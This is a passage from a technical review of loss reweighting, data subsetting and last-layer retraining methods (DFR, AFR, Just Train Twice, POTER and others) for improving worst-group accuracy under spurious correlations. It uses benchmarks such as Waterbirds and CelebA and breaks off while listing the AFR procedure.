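When the data are not separable, weights have a lasting effect. Xu and colleagues divide such data into a separable part and a remainder, and they prove that the weights determine the solution on the remainder. Their result for neural networks is weaker. If the network fits all the data and the regularization is vanishingly weak, the smallest margin, adjusted for the size of the parameters, approaches the same maximum under any bounded weights. Different networks can share that smallest margin, so the result does not prove that networks trained with different weights classify new examples alike.

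The theory about the end of training does not explain why weights help at the beginning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it improved on common and rare digits together, by about step 70.

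They explain this with a simplified model in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the matrix of labels. If common classes are R times as large as rare ones, distinctions among the common classes are about √R times as strong. At R = 10, the model takes about 3.2 times as long to learn distinctions among rare classes as among common ones. Weights proportional to 1/√(class size) make the times equal, but training reaches the same solution with or without them. Early stopping helps because it ends training while the difference in speed still affects the result. However, the analysis covers only rare classes. A rare group within a class presents an additional problem, because a spurious feature fits most of that class.

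### Why larger models can do worse on minority groups

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* weighted each example in inverse proportion to the frequency of its true group, so its experiments show what weighting can achieve when group labels are available and correct.

Among ResNet-10 image networks of increasing width trained on CelebA, the narrowest misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. As width increased, the training errors disappeared, but worst-group test error rose to over 60%. Average test error fell over the same range, so selecting a network by average error alone would have favored a wide one.

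In one Waterbirds experiment, a logistic regression was fitted to random combinations of a fixed pretrained network's features, with the number of combinations varying from 1 to 10,000. The lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, came from a model with 90 combinations. Among models large enough to fit every training image, the lowest worst-group error was 42.4%. Like last-layer retraining, this experiment trained only a linear classifier on fixed features. Loss weights can therefore fail even when only one layer is trained, if that layer has enough inputs to separate the training data.

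The large models classified every blond man in the training set correctly but misclassified most new ones. The researchers call this memorization, meaning that the model fits a training example through incidental details that don't help it classify other examples. A large model could instead use the core feature and memorize whatever examples that feature gets wrong. The researchers hypothesize that training leads to the solution with the fewest memorized examples.

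They examined this with 3,000 artificial examples, each with 100 core and 100 spurious features. The spurious attribute matched the label in 90% of the examples, and the core features were much noisier than the spurious ones. The settings allow a rough count of what each solution has to memorize:

| Training data | Memorized if the model uses core features | Memorized if the model uses spurious features |
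|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 examples | About 476 | 300 |
| 600 examples, 150 from each group | About 95 | 300 |

Because of the noise, even the best use of the core features misclassifies 15.9% of the examples. The spurious features indicate the spurious attribute almost perfectly, so a model that relies on them has to memorize only the minority groups, which takes less memorization on the full data than relying on the core features.

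The results agreed with this account. The best worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious signal with noise or made the groups equal in size, a model large enough to fit all the training data did best. Large models thus did worse only when the groups were unbalanced and the spurious features were informative enough relative to the core features.

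The maximum-margin classifier is also the one that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest parameters. Memorizing an example requires larger parameters. In a simplified linear model, the paper proves that the squared size of the parameters grows with the number of minority examples if the classifier uses the spurious feature, and with the total number of examples if it uses the core feature. Worst-group error is then at least two thirds for a sufficiently large model, compared with less than a quarter for a small one. The proof requires an extreme imbalance, with at most one minority example in 2,001, so the experiments are better evidence for ordinary datasets.

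### Why discarding data still works

Subsetting the data to make the groups equal in size changes how many examples a solution has to memorize, which weighting the loss does not do. In the second row of the table, a solution that uses the core features now has fewer examples to memorize than one that uses the spurious features. On CelebA, a large network trained on equal groups had a worst-group error of 15.1%, although subsetting left it only 3.4% of the images. The narrow network trained with weights on all the images had a worst-group error of 25.6% and about the same average error as the large one.

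Weighting and upsampling can still be useful in large networks. Idrissi and colleagues found group upsampling nearly as good as group subsetting on CelebA when they stopped each run at its peak performance, well before the limit the theory describes.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* offers a geometric explanation that doesn't involve memorization. In one dimension, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the two closest examples of opposite classes. It therefore depends on the extreme members of each class, and the extremes of a larger class tend to lie farther out. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.5, and the largest of 10,000 averages 3.9.

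Suppose that 10,000 landbirds are normally distributed around −4 and 100 waterbirds around +4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The landbird and waterbird closest to each other are at about −0.15 and 1.49, which puts the boundary midway between them, near 0.67 instead of 0. Very few waterbirds are misclassified with either boundary, but the shift makes these errors about 14 times as frequent. Reducing the number of landbirds to 100 brings the boundary back to 0 on average. If the classes are balanced but the groups within them are not, the boundary tilts towards the spurious feature instead of shifting.

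The paper attributes this to heavy tails, but its theorems cover the normal distribution, whose tails are light by the usual definition. The theorems depend on the extremes continuing to move outward as the sample grows. For a uniform distribution, which has a fixed limit, the extremes barely move and discarding data brings no benefit.

In the accompanying experiments, retraining the last layer on groups of equal size raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were nearly as large with only the four combinations of features that explain about 99% of the variance. The features of Waterbirds images had visible tails. These results are good evidence for subsetting but weaker evidence for the explanation, because the experiments didn't vary the tails or test loss weights as an alternative.

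### Loss functions that keep the effect

Another remedy is to change the loss so that the adjustment grows along with the margins. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, propose the vector-scaling loss, which for two classes is

ω · log(1 + e^(ι − Δ · m))

Each class or group has its own ordinary loss weight ω, a constant ι added inside the exponential, and a factor Δ that multiplies the margin. Kini and colleagues prove that ω and ι do not affect the final direction of a linear classifier trained on separable data, but Δ does. If Δ is half as large for the rare class as for the common one, the rare class gets twice the margin.

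In the problem with two examples, setting Δ to 0.5 for the positive example and 1 for the negative one eventually moves the boundary to −1/3, where it stays. But a smaller Δ also makes the gradient smaller, so the boundary starts on the wrong side of 0, at +1/3, and crosses 0 only at t = 4. Kini and colleagues therefore combine Δ with the additive term ι, which favors the rare class early in training.

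They tested a group version on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, training for 300 epochs and averaging over ten runs. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with ordinary cross-entropy, 70.1% with the additive term, 75.4% with the multiplicative factor and 76.7% with both. Group DRO reached 75.2% alone and 79.9% when combined with the multiplicative factor. The standard deviations were mostly about 2 points, so the multiplicative factor clearly beats cross-entropy, but its 0.2-point lead over group DRO alone is too small to rank the two.

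*On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2022) extends the theory to data with separate core and spurious features. It proves that a suitably tuned vector-scaling loss can achieve a low worst-group error however unbalanced the groups are. The result requires far more features than examples, and core features at least as strong as the spurious ones.

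Wang and colleagues keep ordinary weights but replace the exponential tail of the loss with a polynomial one. If the loss is 1/m for a large margin m, a weight c turns it into c/m = 1/(m/c). The weight then divides the margin instead of subtracting a constant from it, so its effect doesn't fade. With two examples and a weight of 256, the boundary stays at −0.73. In experiments that included CelebA, this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

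The group version of the vector-scaling loss needs group labels on the training data, which are unavailable in the problem AFR addresses. A loss with a polynomial tail can take weights from any source, but AFR uses weighted cross-entropy. Its weights can have a lasting effect only if the retrained layer cannot separate the data, or if regularization or early stopping limits the layer's training.

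### Weights in last-layer retraining

*Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies last-layer retraining when the ratio of features to examples, δ = d/n, is between 0 and 1 and the data often cannot be separated. In its model, the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. The class centers are at +μ and −μ, and the length of μ is the signal strength s. The minority class makes up a share π₊ of the data, and the majority class π₋. The classifier minimizes the squared loss ½(m − 1)², with weight ρ on the minority class and 1 on the majority class.

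With unlimited data the best weight is the class ratio, π₋/π₊. For limited data, they derive

ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ / (2π₊ − δ), provided that δ < 2π₊

This weight gives the two classes equal error rates. If δ exceeds 2π₊, no weight can do this, and the minority class has the higher error no matter how large its weight is.

Take a minority share of 0.2, a ratio δ of 0.2 and a signal strength of 2. The class ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the correction is 3 · 0.2/(0.4 − 0.2) = 3, so the recommended weight is 7. The error of both classes is then

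Q(s² · √(1 − Δ) / √(Δ + s²)), with Δ = δ/(4π₊) + δ/(4π₋)

Here Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and Δ is unrelated to the factor in the vector-scaling loss. In this case Δ is 0.3125, and the error is Q(1.60), or 5.5%.

Downsampling, which is subsetting applied to the classes, keeps only 40% of the data, which raises δ from 0.2 to 0.5. With equal classes, the same formula gives Q(1.33), or 9.1%. The table also includes results for two other weights, obtained by solving the paper's equations.

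| Method | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Weight 4 (class ratio) | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Weight 7 (formula) | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Downsampling | 9.1% | 9.1% |

With unlimited data, the error would be 2.3%. Weighting removes more than half of the avoidable minority error, and downsampling removes almost none. This reverses the ranking found in large networks, where weights had little lasting effect and discarding data helped. When the data are not separable, weights work as intended, and discarding examples mainly makes the fit noisier.

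Stromberg and colleagues write that their weight strongly outperforms the class ratio in this case, but the difference in worst-class error is only about 0.1 percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit comes from using either weight instead of none.

The formula can also give too large a weight. Its optimality assumes that a larger minority weight always lowers the minority error, as they report from their simulations. Their equations contradict this assumption when δ is 0.3 and the other values stay the same. The formula then gives a weight of 13 and an error of 8.4% for both classes, while using the class ratio of 4 as the weight gives a worst-class error of 7.9%. A very large weight makes the fit depend on a small part of the data, and the added noise can outweigh the benefit of better balance.

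Applying the formula to real networks requires choosing a value for d. Stromberg and colleagues found that most of the features of their ResNet-34 carried little information, so they counted only the directions needed to explain 99% of the variance. This gave d = 3 for recognizing straight hair in CelebA and d = 2 for telling planes from trucks in CIFAR-10. With only 20 retraining images, weighting by the formula gave higher worst-class accuracy than weighting by the class ratio on both tasks. With 1,000 CelebA images, the formula's weight was not the best, which they attribute to a shift between validation and test data or to poor generalization.

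The results apply only partly to AFR. They assume normally distributed features and squared loss, while AFR uses cross-entropy. They also concern weights for whole classes, whereas AFR weights each example separately to target groups within a class. Stromberg and colleagues say their framework can accommodate group weights, but they derive no formula for them and mention spurious correlations as a case that would need a richer model of the data.

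Whether the data AFR retrains on is separable depends on the dataset. A fifth of the CelebA training set is about 32,600 images, many more than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. The reweighting set for Waterbirds has only 959 images, so a linear layer on those features can generally fit all of them. Most of the features' variance lies in a few directions, and a short or strongly regularized run may rely mainly on those. But if retraining continued for long enough without strong regularization, the loss weights on Waterbirds would gradually lose their effect, as they do in a large network.

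## Identifying minority examples from a model's errors

Reweighting helps minority groups only if it upweights the right examples. Without group labels, AFR and several earlier methods choose those examples from a model's mistakes. They assume that a model that relies on a spurious feature will make errors where the feature points to the wrong class.

### What the inference assumes

The argument has three steps, and each can fail.

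1. The model relies on the spurious feature. This assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature.
2. The model therefore errs where the spurious feature misleads. This assumes that it hasn't learned those examples in some other way. A large network breaks the assumption on its own training set, because it can memorize every minority example.
3. The model's errors therefore mark minority examples. This assumes that errors have few other causes. Wrong labels, rare classes and examples that are hard for any model all produce errors too.

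The assumption that few errors have causes other than the spurious feature is hard to meet because minority examples are so rare. Suppose a model misclassified all 240 minority images in the Waterbirds training set and only 5% of the other 4,555. Almost half of its errors would come from the majority groups.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested whether a network relies on a spurious feature only when it is easier to learn than the intended one. They used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which nearly every image of a given digit has the same color. With 99% of the training images following this pattern, a network trained to recognize digits reached 50.3% accuracy on test images whose colors were unrelated to the digits, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. When the task was to recognize color instead, the correlated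 digit did no harm, and accuracy was 99.97%. Experiments with objects and types of image corruption showed the same asymmetry.

The training curves also depended on which feature was easier to learn. When the spurious feature was easier, the loss on examples that fit the correlation quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on the other examples rose before it began to fall. When the core feature was easier, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. So high loss separates the groups for a period early in training, but only if the spurious feature is easier to learn.

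### Making the first model fail

Learning from Failure, the method in the paper of that name, trains two networks side by side. One is deliberately biased, and its failures determine the weights for the other. The biased network minimizes the generalized cross-entropy

(1 − p_y^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y^q. With q = 0.5, an example that the network already predicts with probability 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient, and one with probability 0.01 keeps 10%. The network therefore concentrates on what it found easy at the start.

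The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy, with the weight

W(x) = CE_B(x) / (CE_B(x) + CE_D(x))

on each example, where CE_B is the loss of the biased network and CE_D is the loss of the second one. Suppose the second network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5. If the biased network gives it 0.01, the weight is 0.87. If the biased network gives it 0.99, the weight is 0.014.

On Colored MNIST with 99.5% of images following the correlation, Nam and colleagues raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) later tested their method on a five-class version with an equally strong correlation and reported 25.0% average accuracy and 0% on the worst group. The tasks differ, but the large gap suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings.

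*Just Train Twice* replaces the deliberately biased network with an ordinary one that stops training early. The examples that this first model misclassifies form the error set E. A second model then trains from the beginning on the loss

J(θ) = λ · Σ_{i in E} ℓ(x_i, y_i; θ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(x_i, y_i; θ)

In practice, the second model trains on a dataset that contains λ copies of each example in E and one copy of every other example. Setting λ to 1 gives standard training. Qiu and colleagues restate this loss with each sum divided by its number of examples, so that setting λ to 1 gives E as much total weight as all the other examples combined. On Waterbirds, the original loss would need a λ of about 18 to do that.

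The first model has to stop training early because its errors are collected from the same data it trains on. With too little training it misclassifies examples of every kind, and with too much it fits every example and leaves no errors to collect. In Waterbirds experiments that trained the first model for 20 to 100 epochs, the final worst-group accuracy was high only at 40 to 60 epochs.

The error set also works best if it is updated rarely. On Waterbirds, recomputing it from the second model every 10 epochs gave 77.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 88.6% for every 50 epochs and 86.7% for a fixed set. The paper leaves the reason open, but a plausible one is that minority examples drop out of the set as soon as the second model learns them, and then lose their extra weight.

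### Which examples the errors contain

The precision and recall figures in *Just Train Twice* imply that its Waterbirds error set has about 257 images. The set includes 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land but only about 69 of the 184 landbirds on water. More than half of it, about 136 images, consists of waterbirds on water, a majority group. The paper attributes this to class imbalance, since waterbirds are the rarer class.

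These majority images are useful, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy only to 86.0%. On Waterbirds, at least, the method works by changing the mix of groups, and the choice of individual images hardly matters.

On CelebA, the error set contains 95% of the blond men in the training data, but they make up only 9.4% of the set. About three quarters of the set are blond women, for whom the correlation holds. This is expected because gender is a weak cue for hair color. A model that used only gender would predict that nobody is blond, so its errors would include every blond person and wouldn't separate the men from the women. Errors are even less useful for identifying the worst group on MultiNLI, where it makes up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the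 error set.

### Pairs and clusters

A model's predictions can also serve as a rough substitute for the spurious attribute. Zhang and colleagues use them in Correct-n-Contrast to train a second network's features by comparing examples. For each example, called the anchor, the method selects

- positives, which have the same class as the anchor but a different prediction from the first model
- negatives, which have a different class but the same prediction.

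If the anchor is a waterbird on water that the first model got right, a typical positive is a waterbird on land that it called a landbird. A typical negative is a landbird on water that it called a waterbird. For an anchor with features z and a positive with features z⁺, the contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(z · z⁺/τ) / (Σ exp(z · z⁺_m/τ) + Σ exp(z · z⁻_n/τ)) ]

where the sums run over all the positives and negatives and τ is a scaling constant. Minimizing it moves the anchor's features towards those of the positives, with which it shares the bird, and away from those of the negatives, with which it shares the background. The network minimizes this loss together with ordinary cross-entropy.

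On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 62.3% when they chose pairs by class alone, about the same as for ERM, and 88.5% when they also used the first model's predictions. The first model again needs early stopping or strong regularization, because if it fits every label, all examples of a class get the same prediction.

Zhang and colleagues report that their first model predicted the spurious attribute with 94.7% accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA. If these figures refer to the training data, where the method uses the predictions, the Waterbirds figure is barely informative. The class label matches the background in 95.0% of the Waterbirds training images, so a model that made no errors would score slightly higher while identifying no minority examples. The CelebA figure is more informative, because hair color matches gender in only 55% of the training images.

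*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) presents GEORGE, a method that looks for groups in a model's features instead of its predictions. GEORGE trains an ordinary model, compresses its features to a few dimensions and divides each class into clusters. An automatic criterion sets the number of clusters, and the procedure searches for small clusters, which standard clustering often missed. GEORGE then trains a second model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

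If two subgroups of a class had the same distribution in feature space, the model would be equally accurate on both, since its prediction depends only on the features. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the features separate the subgroups to some extent. However, the separation is only guaranteed to be as large as the gap, and a clustering algorithm may still divide the class in some other way.

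Sohoni and colleagues clustered the model's own features and found a cluster that contained 91% of the waterbirds on land, but those birds made up only 19% of the cluster. On CelebA, one cluster contained 88% of the blond men, who made up 14% of it, and worst-group accuracy rose only from 40.3% to 53.7%. When they clustered the features of a general-purpose image network instead, blond men made up 93% of the best cluster, and worst-group accuracy reached 87.3%. Those features did worse than the model's own on the other datasets, so neither choice is reliably better.

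### Errors on held-out data

AFR avoids the problem of timing by taking the errors from examples that the base model never trained on. The base model can train to convergence and classify its whole training set correctly, but memorizing one waterbird on land doesn't help it classify another. Qiu and colleagues point out that it will still do much worse on new minority examples than on new majority examples, which is why spurious features are a problem.

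The test accuracies in *Just Train Twice* give a rough idea of how well such errors identify minority images. Its ERM model misclassified 27% of test images in each minority group, 3.7% of waterbirds on water and 0.7% of landbirds on land. In a reweighting set of 959 Waterbirds images with the usual group proportions, these rates would produce about 26 errors, half of them on minority images, which make up 5% of the set.

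The model would still classify almost three quarters of the minority images correctly, including about 8 of the 11 waterbirds on land. A method that upweighted only errors would miss these correctly classified images. AFR instead bases each weight on the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so an example that the model barely gets right also gains some weight.

A drawback of using held-out errors is that the examples set aside can't help train the features. A practitioner who downloads a finished model also can't use its original training data as the reweighting set, because the model may have memorized it.

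### Examples that are hard for other reasons

Sohoni and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model does badly on a subgroup. One is imbalance, which better weights can correct. The other is inherent hardness, where the subgroup resembles another class so closely that every available model makes errors on it.

Their experiment on skin lesions illustrates the difference. The task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, and 48% of the benign images contained a brightly colored patch that made them very easy to classify. Among benign images without a patch, most runs of GEORGE found a separate cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had required a biopsy for diagnosis. The standard model's area under the ROC curve was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsy subgroup. The clusters had correctly identified a subgroup on which the model did worse, but giving it more weight didn't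 help. The subgroup's score was 0.876 after training on the clusters and 0.875 after group DRO with the true subgroup labels. Errors alone don't show whether more weight would help, so a method based on them also gives weight to examples that cannot benefit from it.

### Wrong labels

Mislabeled examples are a more serious problem because giving them extra weight is harmful. Networks learn minority examples late, and Nam and colleagues compare this to earlier findings that networks also learn randomly labeled images late. An example with high loss may therefore be either a minority example or a mislabeled one.

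Even a modest rate of label errors can leave a small group with more mislabeled images than correct ones. If 10% of the Waterbirds training labels were flipped at random, about 350 landbirds on land would be labeled "waterbird", while only about 50 of the 56 real waterbirds on land would keep that label. Nearly seven in eight images labeled as waterbirds on land would be mislabeled. Correct background annotations wouldn't help, since they would put all of these images into the same group.

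Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent. POTER is their method, and they took the Just Train Twice results from an earlier paper.

| Method | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
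| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

AFR dropped about 30 points at the lowest noise level. The comparison doesn't include ERM with noisy labels, so it can't show how much of the drop comes from misplaced weights and how much from a base model trained on wrong labels.

AFR was much more robust on CivilComments, where it fell only from 66.2% to 63.3% at 30% label noise. Jo and colleagues attribute this to tuning. With noisy labels, strong weights on poorly predicted comments hurt validation accuracy, so tuning chose nearly uniform weights. By their account, AFR then made little use of the model's errors, and most of its remaining benefit came from class balancing.

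### Two signals that don't use errors

POTER replaces the loss with a comparison to a reference set. It uses optimal transport, which finds how to turn one distribution into another while minimizing the total squared distance that examples move in feature space. Jo and colleagues calculate, separately for each class, how to move the training examples onto a reference set with the desired mix of groups. The solution assigns each training example i a number f_i, which measures how much the minimum total would rise if that example counted for more. The example's weight is proportional to exp(−f_i/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights differ.

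A landbird mislabeled "waterbird" tends to lie far from the reference waterbirds and gets little weight. An ordinary waterbird on water also gets little weight, because the training data contain more such images than are needed to match the reference set. The average weights on Waterbirds without added noise were 10.2 for waterbirds on land, 6.3 for landbirds on water, 1.9 for waterbirds on water and 0.3 for landbirds on land. The last step is a single standard training run with these weights.

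When Jo and colleagues used only each image's distance to its nearest reference images instead of optimal transport, worst-group accuracy dropped from 90.9% to 76.7%. Many similar training images can all be close to the same reference image, but optimal transport limits how much of the training set can be matched to each reference image.

POTER is impressively robust to noise, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing group labels. Its standard reference set for Waterbirds consists of 599 correctly labeled validation images from the two minority groups. A variant without group labels used the whole validation set and still reached 89.3%. But the Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds within each class, which a random sample of the training distribution would lack.

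In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) looks for a signal in the training set after the model has fitted it. The method blurs each training image and records whether the model's prediction changes. It then splits each class by whether the prediction changed and retrains with all the resulting pseudo-groups sampled equally often. The method doesn't require group labels or choosing when to stop training.

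The next table shows the share of each Waterbirds group that each of three signals picks out. The error-set shares are calculated from the reported precision and enrichment figures. The columns come from different models, so small differences between them mean little.

| Group | In the error set of Just Train Twice | Misclassified by ERM in testing | Prediction changed by blur |
|---|---|---|---|
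| Landbirds on land | 0.1% | 0.7% | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 37% | 26.7% | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 27.4% | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 13% | 3.7% | 3.5% |

Blurring identified 70% of minority images, but 63% of the images it flagged belonged to majority groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar balanced the true groups.

Kumar attributes the signal to memorization, arguing that the network fits minority images one by one and that such fits break easily. But the blur was strong enough to destroy fine detail while preserving coarse shapes and colors. It may have hidden the bird and left the background visible, in which case predictions would change wherever the background doesn't match the bird. If so, the method would fail when the spurious feature is a fine detail, such as the marks a scanner leaves on an X-ray. The experiment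 doesn't show which explanation is right. It covers one dataset, one random seed and one blur strength, with no matched comparison to other methods.

### When the core feature is the easier one

All of these methods depend on some assumption about which feature is spurious. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that a method using only inputs and class labels cannot avoid this. They call the core features "invariant" because their relation to the label stays the same across environments, such as different data sources.

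Their example has two binary features and a binary label. Feature A matches the label in 75% of cases and feature B in 85%:

| | B matches the label | B does not match |
|---|---|---|
| A matches the label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| A does not match | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Two processes can produce these data. In one, A is the core feature and determines the label with 75% reliability, while B matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, B is the core feature, with 85% reliability, and A matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. With equal amounts of data from both environments, the mixtures are identical. An algorithm that receives only the mixture can't distinguish the two processes, so whatever it learns will be wrong for at least one of them.

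In the same example, a model that relies on B is wrong in 15% of cases. If we upweight those errors until they have as much total weight as the other cases, B matches the label in only half of the weighted data, while A still matches it in 75%. Retraining therefore moves the model from B to A, which helps if A is the core feature and does harm if B is.

Lin and colleagues tested both cases with colored digits. In CMNIST, digit shape is the core feature, and color is spurious but stronger. In their new dataset, MCOLOR, the roles are reversed. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. EIIL, an earlier method, infers environments from the errors of an ERM model, while IRM must be given the environments.

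| Method | CMNIST test accuracy | MCOLOR test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL shows the reversal most clearly, since it greatly helped the model on CMNIST but badly hurt it on MCOLOR. Learning from Failure helped little on CMNIST and did 6 points worse than ERM on MCOLOR. In the experiments of Nam and colleagues, an easy core feature did no harm because color completely determined the label, leaving almost no errors to upweight. In MCOLOR, 15% of the labels contradict the color, and upweighting those examples favors the digit's shape.

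The general theorem in *ZIN* shows that for any such mixture, a different division into core and spurious features would produce the same data. Lin and colleagues conclude that methods need either additional information, such as the time or place of each observation, or an explicit assumption. According to them, Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure assume that the first model relies heavily on the spurious feature.

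Qiu and colleagues give two reasons why AFR's results don't contradict this. The first is that AFR does use additional information, because they tuned it with validation group labels. This answer is sound, but it also concedes the point. On a task like MCOLOR, where upweighting errors does damage, tuning with those labels would favor weaker weights.

The paper's other reason is that AFR doesn't try to learn invariant features and only retrains the last layer on features that ERM has already learned. This is a weaker defense, because retraining the last layer with errors upweighted still means choosing between A and B. Without group labels for the validation data, AFR has to make that choice by assuming that the feature its base model prefers is the spurious one.

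## The AFR algorithm, step by step

AFR builds on deep feature reweighting (DFR). Like DFR, it refits only the last layer, but it uses ordinary training data with loss weights instead of the group-balanced data that DFR needs.

### Deep feature reweighting

A network can fail on waterbirds on land because its feature extractor learned only the background, or because the extractor learned both the bird and the background but the last layer relies too much on the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that the fault usually lies in the last layer. In that case, fitting a new last layer can correct the model, provided that the background and the label are uncorrelated in the data used.

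On Waterbirds, DFR works as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 with ERM on the full training set.
2. Take 133 validation images from each of the four groups, which is all there are of the two smallest.
3. Run these 532 images through the network and store their 2,048 features, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one by logistic regression.
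5. Repeat the selection and the fit ten times, and average the resulting weights.

The fit has almost four times as many features as images, so it could easily pick up accidental patterns. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% for the base model to 92.9% with DFR, but only to 87.7% without the penalty. On CelebA, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. A single fit there gave about 85%, while averaging three fits gave 88.6%.

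### Evidence that ERM learns the core feature

If the extractor has learned the bird's features, the network should do well when the background is removed. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each one on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
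|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the label | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the label in 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches the label | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any counterexamples recognized the birds almost as well as the one trained on birds alone. The class score for an image was also close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. This fits the idea that the extractor processes the bird and the background almost separately and the last layer adds the results.

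However, all these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Refitting a last layer on ImageNet features, without first training the network on Waterbirds, gave 88.7% worst-group accuracy. Without pretraining, DFR reached only 53.9%. So on Waterbirds, the bird features seem to come largely from pretraining, and ERM on 4,795 images mostly preserves them. CelebA is better evidence that ERM itself learns the core feature. It has 34 times as many training images, and DFR reached 85.0% there without pretraining, compared with 73.1% on ImageNet features alone.

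A harder test used images with a spurious feature in the top half, a 0 or a 1, and the core feature in the bottom half. The core feature was one of two other digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top half always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A logistic regression on their features could still identify the core feature with high accuracy for the digits and clothes, but not for the vehicles.

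A control experiment weakens part of this result. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top halves alone and then refitted its last layer to predict the bottom halves. It reached 92.1% on the clothes, about the same as the network trained on both halves, so the accuracy on clothes doesn't show that ERM had learned anything about them. On the digits, the control reached 92%, compared with 99% for the network trained on both halves. When 1% or 5% of the training images broke the correlation, the features learned from both halves beat the control on all three tasks and nearly matched those of a network trained without the spurious half. The evidence is therefore strong for data with some counterexamples, which all the benchmarks have.

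### Why the refit needs new images

DFR can also draw its balanced set from the training data, but this works less well. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% with training images and 88.3% with validation images. Kirichenko and colleagues then removed all blond men from ERM training and used those images only for the refit. Refitting raised the base model's worst-group accuracy from 21.7% to 89.0%.

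So the extractor trained without any images of blond men was more useful than the one trained on all 1,387. According to the researchers, a network's features for minority images it has trained on differ from its features for new images of the same kind, so a last layer fitted to the training images works poorly on new ones. On Waterbirds, removing the minority groups made little difference (89.9% against 90.2%). The feature shift is one reason for AFR to hold data out of base training. The other is that a converged network's errors on its own training images are uninformative.

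### Where refitting the last layer falls short

Reweighting cannot recover a core feature that the extractor has dropped. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard key attributes towards the last layer. They fitted the classifier on selected features from all layers instead, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined DFR on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. AFR shares this limit because it also reuses ERM features.

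Refitting more layers doesn't necessarily help when balanced data are scarce. On the Waterbirds validation images, refitting the last two layers gave 93.1%, the same as refitting only the last layer, while retraining every layer from scratch gave 35.6%.

### The AFR procedure

DFR needs group labels to build its balanced set. Qiu and colleagues remove that requirement with the following procedure:

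1. Split the training set at random into 80% for base training and 20% for the reweighting set. On Waterbirds, these parts have 3,836 and 959 images.
2. Train the base model on the larger part with ordinary ERM until it converges, usually at close to 100% training accuracy.
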